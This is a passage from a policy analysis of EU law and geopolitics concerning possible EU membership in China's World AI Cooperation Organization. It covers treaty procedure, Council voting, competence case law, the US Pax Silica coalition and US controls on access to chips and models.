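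## How the EU would decide, and whether its law allows membership

To join WAICO, the EU would have to conclude an international agreement under the procedure in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The institutions cannot agree to skip this procedure. *Institutional balance and the duty of cooperation in treaty-making under EU law* quotes a judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, called Article 218 a provision "of constitutional scope".

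EU law does not rule out WAICO because China founded it. Article 216 allows the EU to enter an agreement with other countries or international organizations when, for example, it needs one to achieve an objective of its policies. The first legal obstacle may lie in WAICO's own founding agreement, which might have no regional organization clause. If it has one, the EU would go through these steps:

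| Step | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to open talks | The Commission | The Commission, by not making one |
| Mandate | The Council | A blocking minority of member states |
| Negotiation | Usually the Commission | Either side, by refusing the other's terms |
| Signature | The Council, on the negotiator's proposal | The Commission or a blocking minority |
| Consent | The European Parliament | A majority of those voting |
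| Conclusion | The Council, on the negotiator's proposal | The Commission or a blocking minority |

### From recommendation to conclusion

Member states can urge the Commission to recommend talks, but they cannot open talks without a recommendation. If the agreement mainly concerned foreign and security policy, the High Representative would make the recommendation instead. The briefing of national experts that Rapporteur reported was at most preparation for a recommendation.

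The Council can attach instructions to the mandate and appoint a committee of national officials whom the negotiator must consult. The EU would have less to negotiate with WAICO than usual, because the signatories have already settled the text. The talks would mostly concern the EU's votes, its budget contribution and its relationship to any member states that also joined. If the governments had seen the agreement by then, the vote on the mandate would therefore be close to a vote on membership.

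The EU might not need to sign WAICO's agreement to join. Many treaties close for signature after a fixed period, and latecomers then accede in a single step. It is unclear whether WAICO's agreement has a deadline for signing.

Parliament must consent to an agreement that sets up a specific institutional framework, has important budgetary implications, or covers a field in which Parliament and the Council legislate together. WAICO almost certainly meets the first condition because it has its own organs and decision procedure. It probably meets the third because Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act together. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 introduced the third condition, and *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU* says the treaty strengthened Parliament's role in treaty-making to an unprecedented extent.

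Members of Parliament have used this power to reject treaties that the EU had already signed. In July 2012 they voted down the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39, and it never took effect in the EU.

### Counting the votes in the Council

The Council normally acts by qualified majority throughout the procedure. This requires the support of at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), which must together have at least 65% of the EU's population (about 293 million of about 450 million people). An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

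One way to block WAICO membership is for 13 governments of any size to oppose it, because only 14 would then remain in favour. The 13 smallest member states could therefore stop the decision, even though they have only about a tenth of the EU's population.

A smaller group can also block if it has more than 35% of the population, about 158 million people, and includes at least four states. Germany and France together have about 34%, just below the threshold. With the Netherlands and Denmark, they would have about 39% and could block. Germany, France and Italy have about 47%, but they are only three states, so they would lose if the other 24 all voted in favour.

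The Council must decide unanimously when the agreement covers a field in which EU legislation requires unanimity. The same applies to association agreements and some agreements with candidate countries, but joining WAICO would involve neither. The most plausible argument for unanimity is that joining would be an act of foreign and security policy, where every government has a veto. If the agreement fell exclusively under that policy, Parliament would also lose its vote.

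That argument would probably fail. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which concerns another AI treaty, explains that the choice of procedure depends on an agreement's main purpose and content. WAICO's known aims are training, technical cooperation and standards. These belong to development, research, trade and internal market policy, where the Council decides by qualified majority. The Council once applied the unanimity rule to a decision on a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan because the agreement contained a few foreign policy provisions. The Court considered those provisions incidental and annulled the decision in 2018. It would likewise look at what the WAICO agreement does, even though a government could fairly say that joining a Chinese-led organization is a geopolitical choice.

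Even so, a single government might get a veto in practice. If the agreement covers both EU and member-state powers, the EU and its member states may all have to join, making it a "mixed agreement". Each state then ratifies separately under its own constitution, and one national parliament can delay the process for years. Most of the EU's trade agreement with Canada took effect provisionally in 2017, but eight years later several national parliaments had still not approved it.

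### Exclusive and shared powers

Whether the agreement would be mixed depends on who has the power to act, which EU lawyers call competence. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The rule comes from a 1971 judgment, *Commission v Council*, usually called ERTA after the European road transport agreement in dispute.

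The six countries then in the European Community had coordinated their position for talks on the working hours of lorry crews. The Community had just adopted its own rules on those hours, and the Commission argued that the governments could no longer negotiate for themselves. The Court agreed in principle that once common rules exist, member states may not take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost, because the talks had begun years earlier and changing negotiators so late could have endangered them.

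Under later case law, an agreement can affect common rules without contradicting them if EU law already covers the area to a large extent. The AI Act's detailed rules therefore leave member states little room to make AI treaties of their own.

The EU has already applied this reasoning to one such treaty. The Council of Europe, which is not an EU institution, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union found that the convention and the AI Act largely overlap, and concluded that the EU had exclusive competence and that only the EU should become a party.

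The same ministers deliberately left the matter open for other AI treaties. The decision's eighth recital requires a separate assessment of each future agreement on AI, "in light of the specific features of each such instrument", presumably because governments wanted to protect their own seats in other forums. The convention is therefore a useful but not decisive precedent for WAICO.

If WAICO mainly delivers aid, the EU's competence would probably not be exclusive. In development cooperation and research, the treaties allow the EU to run its own policies without preventing member states from running theirs. The EU and its member states could then both join a training programme in Shanghai. But if WAICO adopts rules on how companies must test or label AI systems, those rules would overlap with the AI Act, and the argument for exclusive competence would be strong.

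In a 1993 opinion on a chemicals convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Court found that international minimum standards may leave the EU's common rules unaffected when those rules are also minimum standards, because both allow stricter rules. That reasoning would help less here, because the AI Act mostly sets uniform rules that member states may not exceed. A different international standard would therefore be more likely to interfere with it.

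National security remains the member states' responsibility under either reading. In its decision on the convention, the Council of the European Union told the Commission not to take positions on security uses of AI at meetings of the parties. The same limit would presumably apply at WAICO meetings if they covered such uses.

### One member state joining alone

A member state that wanted to join WAICO on its own would therefore need to know what the organization has the power to decide. If the agreement falls under the EU's exclusive competence, the state would need the EU's permission. Otherwise it could join, subject to the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires member states to help the EU carry out its tasks and to avoid endangering its aims.

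The duty can prevent a member state from acting alone even where it shares competence with the EU. In *Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07), Sweden and the Community were both parties to a UN convention on persistent pollutants, an area of shared competence. In 2005 Sweden proposed on its own that the convention should restrict PFOS, a chemical found in firefighting foam, although the member states and the Commission had agreed on a common approach that did not include proposing it at that point. In 2010 the Court found that Sweden had breached its duty by departing from that approach, partly because the proposal could have led to a rule binding on the whole Community.

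The judgment does not amount to a ban on member states joining WAICO. Sweden had undercut an existing strategy, whereas the EU has no published common position on WAICO. A government that joined before the EU had a common position could argue that there was nothing to undermine. That defence would be weaker once the Council gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate or agreed to stay out. In cases against Luxembourg and Germany in 2005, the Court held that states must at least consult the Commission closely once it has a mandate to negotiate on the same subject.

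Germany, France, Italy and other EU countries became founding members of the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) without the EU itself joining. However, few EU rules govern how a member state invests in a development bank. The AIIB is therefore a good precedent for member states joining WAICO separately only if WAICO runs projects rather than setting standards.

An EU country that joined alone would also have limited freedom as a member. In 2009 the Court held that Greece should not have submitted its own proposal on ship security to the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency that the EU cannot join, because the EU had exclusive competence over the subject. Ten years later the Court ruled against Germany for voting against the EU's agreed position in an organization for international rail transport. An EU country in WAICO could probably send trainees to Shanghai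 freely, but on standards close to the AI Act it might have to speak and vote as the Council decided.

The main weakness of these rules is enforcement. The Commission would have to bring an infringement case, which usually takes years, and by then WAICO would have elected its first officials and adopted its early decisions with that country taking part. The Court could order the country to end the breach and later fine it, but under international law it could not end the country's membership in WAICO.

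If WAICO admits only states, the EU could still act through its member states. The ILO admits only states, and the Court said in its 1993 opinion that the Community could act there through the member states, jointly and in the Community's interest. The Council could authorize some or all of the 27 to join WAICO on that basis. This would be legally possible but politically cumbersome, because the governments that had stayed out would have to join.

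### Membership, a convention or a declaration

The EU's closest precedent for full membership is the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), but the 1991 amendment that let the Community join does not fit WAICO well. The amendment admits a regional organization only if most of its member states already belong to the FAO, and no EU country has signed the WAICO agreement. The EU also has only as many votes in the FAO as it has member states entitled to vote there, so the same rule would currently give it no votes in WAICO.

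In the FAO, either the Community or its member states vote on an item, depending on which has competence over it. In 1993 the Council let the member states vote on a fisheries agreement, but in 1996 the Court ruled that the Community should have voted, because the agreement mostly concerned matters within its exclusive competence.

The Paris Agreement on climate change offers a more suitable model for admission. Lewik's *Regional economic integration organization as a party to the agreement* reproduces Article 20, which lets a regional organization join even if none of its member states does, and then binds it to all the agreement's obligations. If member states also join, they and the organization may not exercise the same rights at the same time. The organization must also declare the extent of its competence. But the Paris Agreement counts votes as the FAO does, so a WAICO clause copied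 from it could bind the EU fully and leave it without a vote if no member state joined.

The EU wants a different arrangement under the Council of Europe's AI convention, where it is seeking 27 votes although only the EU is a party. If it fails to get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join too. Similar treatment in WAICO would give the EU 27 votes out of 65, assuming one vote for each of the 38 founding members. China and the other signatories seem unlikely to agree to that. A single vote would be simpler, but it would give the EU the same voting weight as small members such as Dominica.

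The AI convention also shows how long a binding treaty can take. The EU needed three and a half years to get from a negotiating mandate to ratification, even though it had helped to write the treaty and the content largely matched its own law. The Council authorized the Commission to negotiate in November 2022, five months after the talks had started, and the EU signed on 5 September 2024. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council took its decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

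The EU can move faster when governments are determined. It ratified the Paris Agreement in October 2016, less than six months after signing it. But by then it had spent years in climate negotiations with a settled position, and it has no settled position on WAICO. An invitation in October 2026 could hardly have led to membership before 2028 unless joining had become an urgent priority.

A non-binding declaration of cooperation with WAICO would avoid Article 218 and Parliament's veto, but the Council would still have to approve it. In *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), the Court in 2016 annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding understanding with Switzerland about Swiss payments to the EU's newer members. The Council had authorized the talks but not the final text. The Court held that deciding whether such a text serves the EU's interests is a matter of policy, which the treaties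 give to the Council.

The same rule applies to the Pax Silica declaration and would apply to a joint statement with China. Under the judgment, the Commission could have explored the idea in a private conversation in October and reported back, but it could not have committed the EU to even a symbolic partnership.

Observer status might require less than membership. Article 220 TFEU requires the EU to maintain "such relations as are appropriate" with international organizations and makes the Commission and the High Representative responsible for doing so. Officials could probably attend a WAICO meeting as guests without a treaty. A standing arrangement that implied political support for the organization would be harder to separate from the policy choices that C-660/13 reserves to the Council.

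### Could membership weaken the AI Act?

Hárs thinks the EU's approach to AI regulation is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO and notes that public statements about the organization hardly touch on human rights. This may well be right as a political prediction, but it is too early to conclude that the two are legally incompatible, since Hárs had not seen the agreement and two bodies of law can differ greatly without conflicting. For example, the EU and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU has not had to adopt Chinese economic policy.

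But a real conflict between the WAICO agreement and the AI Act would be serious, because the Court ranks agreements that the EU concludes above ordinary EU legislation such as the Act. Under Article 216, these agreements also bind the EU's institutions and its member states. Judges would first try to interpret the Act in line with the WAICO agreement. If they couldn't, a clear and unconditional obligation in the agreement could prevail over the Act. The EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights would still rank above both.

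Most of what China has disclosed is too vague to have such an effect. An aim to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction is not precise enough for a judge to use against a ban or a testing requirement in the AI Act. Decisions that WAICO might take later are a greater risk. The Court has accepted that decisions of bodies set up by the EU's agreements can become part of EU law, as it did in 1990 for the council that manages the association agreement with Turkey. Russia accepted the WAICO agreement without a parliamentary vote, which suggests that WAICO cannot issue binding decisions, but the EU would want to confirm this in the text.

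Drafters can also protect the AI Act directly by following the Council of Europe's AI convention, cited here in its Hungarian version, *Az Európa Tanácsnak a mesterséges intelligenciáról*. Article 22 allows each party to give people wider protection than the convention requires, so the EU can keep any stricter rule in the AI Act. Article 27 lets EU countries that are parties apply EU law among themselves, which would matter if the member states ever joined the new organization alongside the EU. Article 35 lets any party leave with a little over three months' notice.

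Article 22 is the clause the EU would most need in WAICO. It would be more useful than the assurance from 孙 and 周's unnamed sources that membership brings no "unnecessary" limits, because it would let the EU judge which protections are necessary. An exit clause would also help, although leaving an organization is usually more awkward than not joining.

A voluntary WAICO standard would not change the AI Act by itself. Companies can show that they meet many of the Act's requirements by following European standards, but only after the Commission has published references to them in the EU's official journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, those who write these standards are to take account of international ones that are consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests. A WAICO standard on labelling AI-generated images, for example, could therefore influence a European one, but only if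 someone in Europe chose to use it.

Voluntary texts can still acquire legal force through EU law. The EU is not a member of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, and the organisation's recommendations are not binding. But EU wine legislation referred to some of them, and in 2014 the Court held that the Council could set a common position for member states voting on them. It rejected Germany's argument that the Council lacked this power because the EU was not a member and the recommendations were not binding. If EU law ever referred to WAICO standards in this way, the Council could coordinate how member states voted on them, whether or not the EU had joined.

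Trade law offers another route, because WTO members must generally base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rules' purpose. Peru won a case against the EU on this ground in 2002, over which species could be sold as sardines. China or another exporter might one day argue that the AI Act's requirements for a medical device or a machine depart from a WAICO standard.

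The argument would face several obstacles. WTO judges have required that an international standards body be open to all WTO members, and the EU is a member in its own right. This test would be harder to meet if WAICO admitted only states. The EU could also reply that a weak standard does not protect health or fundamental rights as well as the Act does. But joining WAICO, and especially voting for its standards, would make it harder for the EU to argue later that those standards were irrelevant.

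Article 218(11) allows any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission to ask the Court whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless its parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties. A single government that had lost the vote in the Council could still ask for an opinion. Belgium asked for one on the Canada trade agreement in 2017 to settle a domestic dispute, and the Court found no incompatibility 19 months later.

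In 2014, however, the Court blocked the EU's planned accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the EU treaties require the EU to join it. The judges objected partly because an outside court might interfere with their role in interpreting EU law. In 2017 they stopped an agreement with Canada on air passengers' data because it did not protect privacy well enough. Any WAICO provisions on settling disputes or sharing personal data would therefore deserve the closest reading.

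A request for the Court's opinion can come too early or too late. The Court needs enough detail to assess an agreement, and in 1996 it declined to rule on the compatibility of an earlier plan to join the human rights convention because it did not know the terms. It would probably respond the same way to a request about WAICO today unless someone supplied the founding agreement. But a request does not suspend the procedure, and the Court will not give an opinion once the EU has concluded the agreement. Opponents would then have to ask the Court to annul the Council's decision, and the EU would already have obligations to WAICO's other members under international law.

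## The US-led coalition and its demand that partners choose

EU law would let the Union belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition whose declaration the EU signed in June 2026. In August, however, the US State Department drafted a letter to tell partner governments that they could not be in both camps. The letter therefore affects what the EU might lose by accepting China's offer.

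Since December 2025, the United States has asked its partners to sign three easily confused political texts, none of which is a treaty.

| Text | First signed | Subject | Signatories | The EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Supply chains for AI | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Signed in June 2026 |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | Light regulation, joint projects and exports | 35 | Probably did not sign |
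| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Protecting technology and infrastructure | 10 at first | Expected to sign, no confirmation by early December |

### What Pax Silica is

An AI chip can depend on a design from California, a factory in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and minerals refined in China. Through its Pax Silica initiative, the US State Department wants friendly governments to invest together along this supply chain and rely less on single suppliers, such as China for many critical minerals. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed and runs the initiative.

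Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates joined in January 2026 and the Netherlands in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The EU attended the launch only as a guest, as did Taiwan, Canada and the OECD.

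The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and mostly uses soft verbs such as "encourage", "believe" and "seek". The signatories want to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to data centres and the most advanced AI models. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", counter dumping and overcapacity, and help each other enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets up no secretariat, budget or voting system.

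It does not mention China or restrict which other organizations a signatory may join. The closest it comes to such a restriction is a passage on protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Sharing chip designs with a WAICO laboratory might go against the spirit of that passage, but sending trainees to Shanghai would not.

By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts match if ITIF left out Taiwan. At least six EU countries have joined individually: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Bean notes that critics call the coalition unfocused and too centred on the United States, and question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

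### From guest to signatory

The Commission needed the Council's approval even for a non-binding text. Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026) lists the question on the agenda of the member states' ambassadors for 27 March. They failed to agree. According to Paulic's *Semiconductors*, France would have voted against because it feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and that Washington would control how it was run.

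France was the firmest opponent, but others also had doubts. Paulic's *‘Pax Silica’—no new date for green light from EU27*, written after a further meeting on 16 April, reported that seven countries had reservations in March. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Finland wanted to sign quickly, while France still wanted to know how much say the EU would have in governing the initiative.

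By June, French criticism had become harsher. France described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Paris and several other capitals also asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investments.

The dispute was partly about digital sovereignty, which in EU debate means less dependence on foreign suppliers. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* called the timing awkward because the European Commission was promoting a plan to reduce that dependence, including on American companies. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission replied that international cooperation would itself contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. Both sides have a point, since the coalition could make Europe less dependent on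 Chinese minerals and more dependent on American chips.

The Commission persuaded the doubters with a written statement to the Council. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission confirmed that the declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU's regulatory autonomy untouched. Export controls and investment screening would continue under existing EU law. The Commission also promised to keep the Council informed and to seek its guidance on any substantive change to the initiative, a promise that became important in November.

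The ambassadors then approved the signature without discussion on 3 June and left formal adoption to a Council meeting on 8 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticized the process for lacking a prior European Parliament debate and a published impact assessment. A non-binding declaration does not legally require Parliament's consent, but the criticism is stronger if Washington later treats the signature as a binding choice of sides.

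The Commission probably signed Pax Silica on 23 or 24 June. It announced the signing on 25 June without saying when it had taken place, and many reports treat that as the day of signing. Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson who later said that there had been no formal Chinese invitation, told reporters on 25 June that a senior official had travelled to the United States on Tuesday (23 June) to sign, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). A commentator's post from 24 June, reproduced in Brussels Report (2026), already welcomed the EU as a member.

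### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

At the same June summit in Washington, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The declaration, officially titled *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and chips, and easier cross-border investment. The signatories also plan to explore exporting their AI technology together, which would compete with China's offers to the developing world.

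Signing this text did not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reported that Bahrain signed without joining the coalition. Estonia also signed but became only an observer, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

The EU was probably not among the 35. The Commission announced only that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and according to Agence Europe, the Council approved only participation in Pax Silica. Signing would also have been awkward for the Commission because the EU has the AI Act, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized the text the 35 signed as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The full list of signatories, which the State Department published on 26 June, would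 show whether the EU signed.

### The draft letter

The State Department addressed its draft letter to these 35 countries. Reuters saw the draft, and Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* quotes part of it. The department described Pax Silica as a commitment that governments could not combine with "duplicate initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The exact words may have changed slightly in translation.

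If the EU did not sign the AI declaration, the letter was not meant for the Commission. It would still have reached the EU indirectly, because Estonia was an addressee and other member states may have been too. The Commission could hardly treat the letter as irrelevant, since the EU belongs to Pax Silica and the department was describing the obligations of membership.

On 19 August Stanciuc reported that Washington was still drafting the letter. There is no public sign that the State Department sent it. Officials often circulate drafts that their superiors then soften or drop, and someone may have shown this one to Reuters to test the reaction or to prevent the letter from being sent. The draft is good evidence of what some US officials wanted in August, but weaker evidence of settled American policy.

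Neither Il Foglio nor Stanciuc mentions a penalty. The State Department could have removed a country from Pax Silica, kept it out of joint projects or asked the Commerce Department to restrict its access to chips. These penalties would do very different amounts of harm, and a government that received the letter would have had to guess which one Washington had in mind.

The demand also goes beyond what partners agreed to. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI declaration contains an exclusivity clause, so the State Department would have been adding a condition after governments had signed. It could do so, because a political coalition can choose its members. But the EU could reply that it joined relying on American assurances that Pax Silica would not interfere with EU decisions.

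The wording leaves a government some room to argue that it may join WAICO. It rules out initiatives that duplicate Pax Silica and have conflicting expectations, and WAICO may do neither. Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains and investment, while China presents WAICO mainly as a source of training and technical cooperation for developing countries. The overlap would be greater if WAICO's platform for matching buyers and suppliers steered members towards Chinese chips and data centres. WAICO's founding agreement is not widely available, so it is hard for Washington to prove a conflict or for the EU to rule one out.

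### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica at the June summit, where its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed the AI declaration, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Three weeks later it signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.

As far as is known, Washington has not publicly punished Kazakhstan. An obvious way to do so would be to delay or cancel the joint US-Kazakh economic security zone planned in the country, which Helberg announced at the June summit as a way to protect mineral supplies. Jewish Insider reported the plan before Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, so progress on the zone since July would be a better test of American tolerance than the announcement.

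Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but this was probably not a punishment for joining WAICO. Most of the coalition's 25 signatories did not sign that day either, including Greece and Norway, which have not joined WAICO.

The EU should be cautious about taking comfort from Kazakhstan's case. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement before the State Department drafted its letter, so it did not defy a known American demand. It also borders both China and Russia, and Washington has long accepted that it works with all sides. The United States expects more loyalty from the EU, most of whose members are NATO allies, and would probably see EU membership in WAICO as a much greater success for China.

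Looser contact with WAICO seems to carry less risk. Mario Nobile, head of Italy's digital agency, attended the Shanghai conference in July and afterwards publicly agreed with Xi that AI must serve the common good, according to Il Foglio. In November, *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta* (Vinciguerra, 2026) still listed Italy as a participant in Pax Silica. An EU official who observed a WAICO meeting would be taking a similar step, although a standing observer seat would attract more attention.

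### The November dispute

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security, and planned for partners to endorse the new text in San Francisco on the 15th. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to the text's vague definitions, its use of the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy.

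The final text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, helps explain the first objection. Its definition of sensitive technologies covers software, materials and know-how, as well as the components, raw materials and equipment needed to produce them, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Its definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy and digital platforms. These definitions are so broad that a partner could present almost any industrial dispute as a security matter. The mention of digital platforms may have especially worried the Commission, because Washington already objects to EU laws that regulate large American platforms.

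The dispute over "superintelligence" mattered because the word's meaning could determine what a text covered. Researchers normally use it for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Vinciguerra explains. A text could cover ordinary software if it used the word in Trump's sense, but might cover nothing that exists yet if it used the researchers' sense. The AI Act avoids the term and defines "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models". If the EU signed a text with a third set of terms, its officials would have to work out how the categories fit together.

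According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) also reports ten signatories. Neither the European Commission nor any EU country signed.

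Helberg told the Financial Times that the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign the following week. This was probably the week of 16 to 20 November, since 凤凰网 wrote "this week" when it relayed the newspaper's report on 16 November. No confirmation of an EU signature was known by early December. The delay may be procedural, because the Commission would have had to go back to the Council before signing, or the objections may have been harder to resolve than Helberg expected.

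The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, industrial use of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Vinciguerra reports that they also agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection. 凤凰网 stresses that no common control list exists yet and that the declaration does not create binding joint export restrictions on China. The list will matter more to the EU than the declaration. If the list stays advisory, the EU can keep its own controls. But if Washington makes access to American technology depend on following the list, the EU would face pressure to adopt controls it had not chosen.

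French officials feared in the spring that the United States would dominate the coalition's governance. Washington proposed a much broader text less than five months after the EU signed, which supports this concern, but the EU's absence in San Francisco shows that it could still hold back.

China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November by repeating an objection it first made in 2023 to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups, according to 凤凰网. The United States was still dealing directly with Beijing. Trump was due to meet Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on the Thursday after the signing, and Washington was asking China to export more rare earths to the United States and its allies. The EU could fairly ask why it should avoid a Chinese-led forum on AI while the United States negotiates with China. American officials would probably answer that bilateral talks do not lend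 China's organization any legitimacy.

### Access to chips

The EU depends on the United States most obviously for the chips that train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, dominate their design. US export controls can also apply to chips made abroad if they rely on enough American technology, so buying them from a factory in Taiwan does not necessarily avoid the rules.

The US government has already planned to treat EU countries differently. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave ten of them nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and limited access for the other 17. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before it took full effect. A future version could use WAICO membership as a criterion, which would be a particular risk for a member state that joined alone.

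The Commission tried to reduce this risk when it joined Pax Silica. According to Agence Europe, it told the Council that it was taking part on the understanding that the EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced chips. It also said that it would ask Washington to confirm access "without any export restrictions". Its plan to ask for confirmation suggests that it did not consider the guarantee completely secure.

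Cutting off chips would also hurt the United States. Under the same joint statement, the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, as Bertuzzi notes, and Nvidia would lose a large market. The EU also has leverage because the Dutch company ASML dominates production of the machines that chipmakers need. A complete ban over WAICO membership therefore seems unlikely. Slower export licences or lower priority when chips are scarce would hurt the United States less and be harder for the EU to challenge.

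### Access to models

American AI models are easier to withhold than chips. Chips already installed in European data centres keep working after an export ban, but European customers usually reach the most advanced American models over the internet, and the provider can cut off access within hours.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made the American company Anthropic cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models, according to The National. Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. Read literally, the order covered citizens of Britain and Japan, which had helped found Pax Silica six months earlier, as well as EU citizens.

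Asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. Helberg said that the United States was releasing its most advanced models carefully to protect friends and partners from attacks. The concern is reasonable because a model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious damage. But this approach also requires partners to accept an American judgement about when they may use such a model.

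The order weakens one argument against joining WAICO. If the United States may cut off its closest partners anyway, the EU gains less certainty of access by staying out of a Chinese-led organization. Joining can only lose the EU access that it would otherwise have kept, and a ban on all foreigners leaves it with none.

This changes if Washington restricts models but makes exceptions for trusted partners. The EU would then want an exception, and WAICO membership could give American officials a reason to refuse it. Such a system would be a natural next step for the United States because it would protect the most dangerous capabilities while keeping allied customers. The working group on technology security that the San Francisco signatories proposed could design it. Joining WAICO could therefore do the EU more harm even if American restrictions became less severe overall.

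The loss would affect some users more than others. A company that uses AI to summarize documents could switch to an older model, a European one or a Chinese open model without much trouble. A national cybersecurity agency might find it much harder to replace a model that detects flaws in power grids or hospital software, especially if attackers already had something similar. Early access for this kind of defensive work may be worth more to the EU than general commercial access.

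The other benefits of Pax Silica are less certain. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a fund to support minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Helberg has also promised faster customs processing in Panama for partners' AI goods. Losing either benefit would harm the EU far less than losing access to chips or models.

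## The case for and against EU membership

Joining WAICO would expose the EU to American pressure. Whether membership would still be worthwhile depends on what the EU could get in return, which depends partly on how much China wants the EU as a member.

### What China would gain

The EU would be WAICO's first Western member and probably the most valuable one China could recruit. No EU or G7 country is known to have signed the founding agreement. Hárs thought China's emphasis on the Global South could suggest that it did not count on rich countries joining. If the EU joined, China could more easily answer the charge that WAICO is made up of its friends and debtors.

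No Chinese official is known to have explained why China would want the EU in particular to join. Xi spoke more generally, saying in Shanghai that WAICO would unite the international community in developing and governing AI. The state news agency Xinhua quoted UN Secretary-General Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, collects several experts' views. One of them, Veronika Blablová, suggests that WAICO may help China gain more partners, build a standing group of supporters at the UN and open markets for Chinese AI. The EU would be an unreliable supporter at the UN, but it is a very attractive market. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, thinks China wants a venue that makes its approach to governing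 AI seem normal. EU membership would help with that even if European officials disagreed with China at every meeting.

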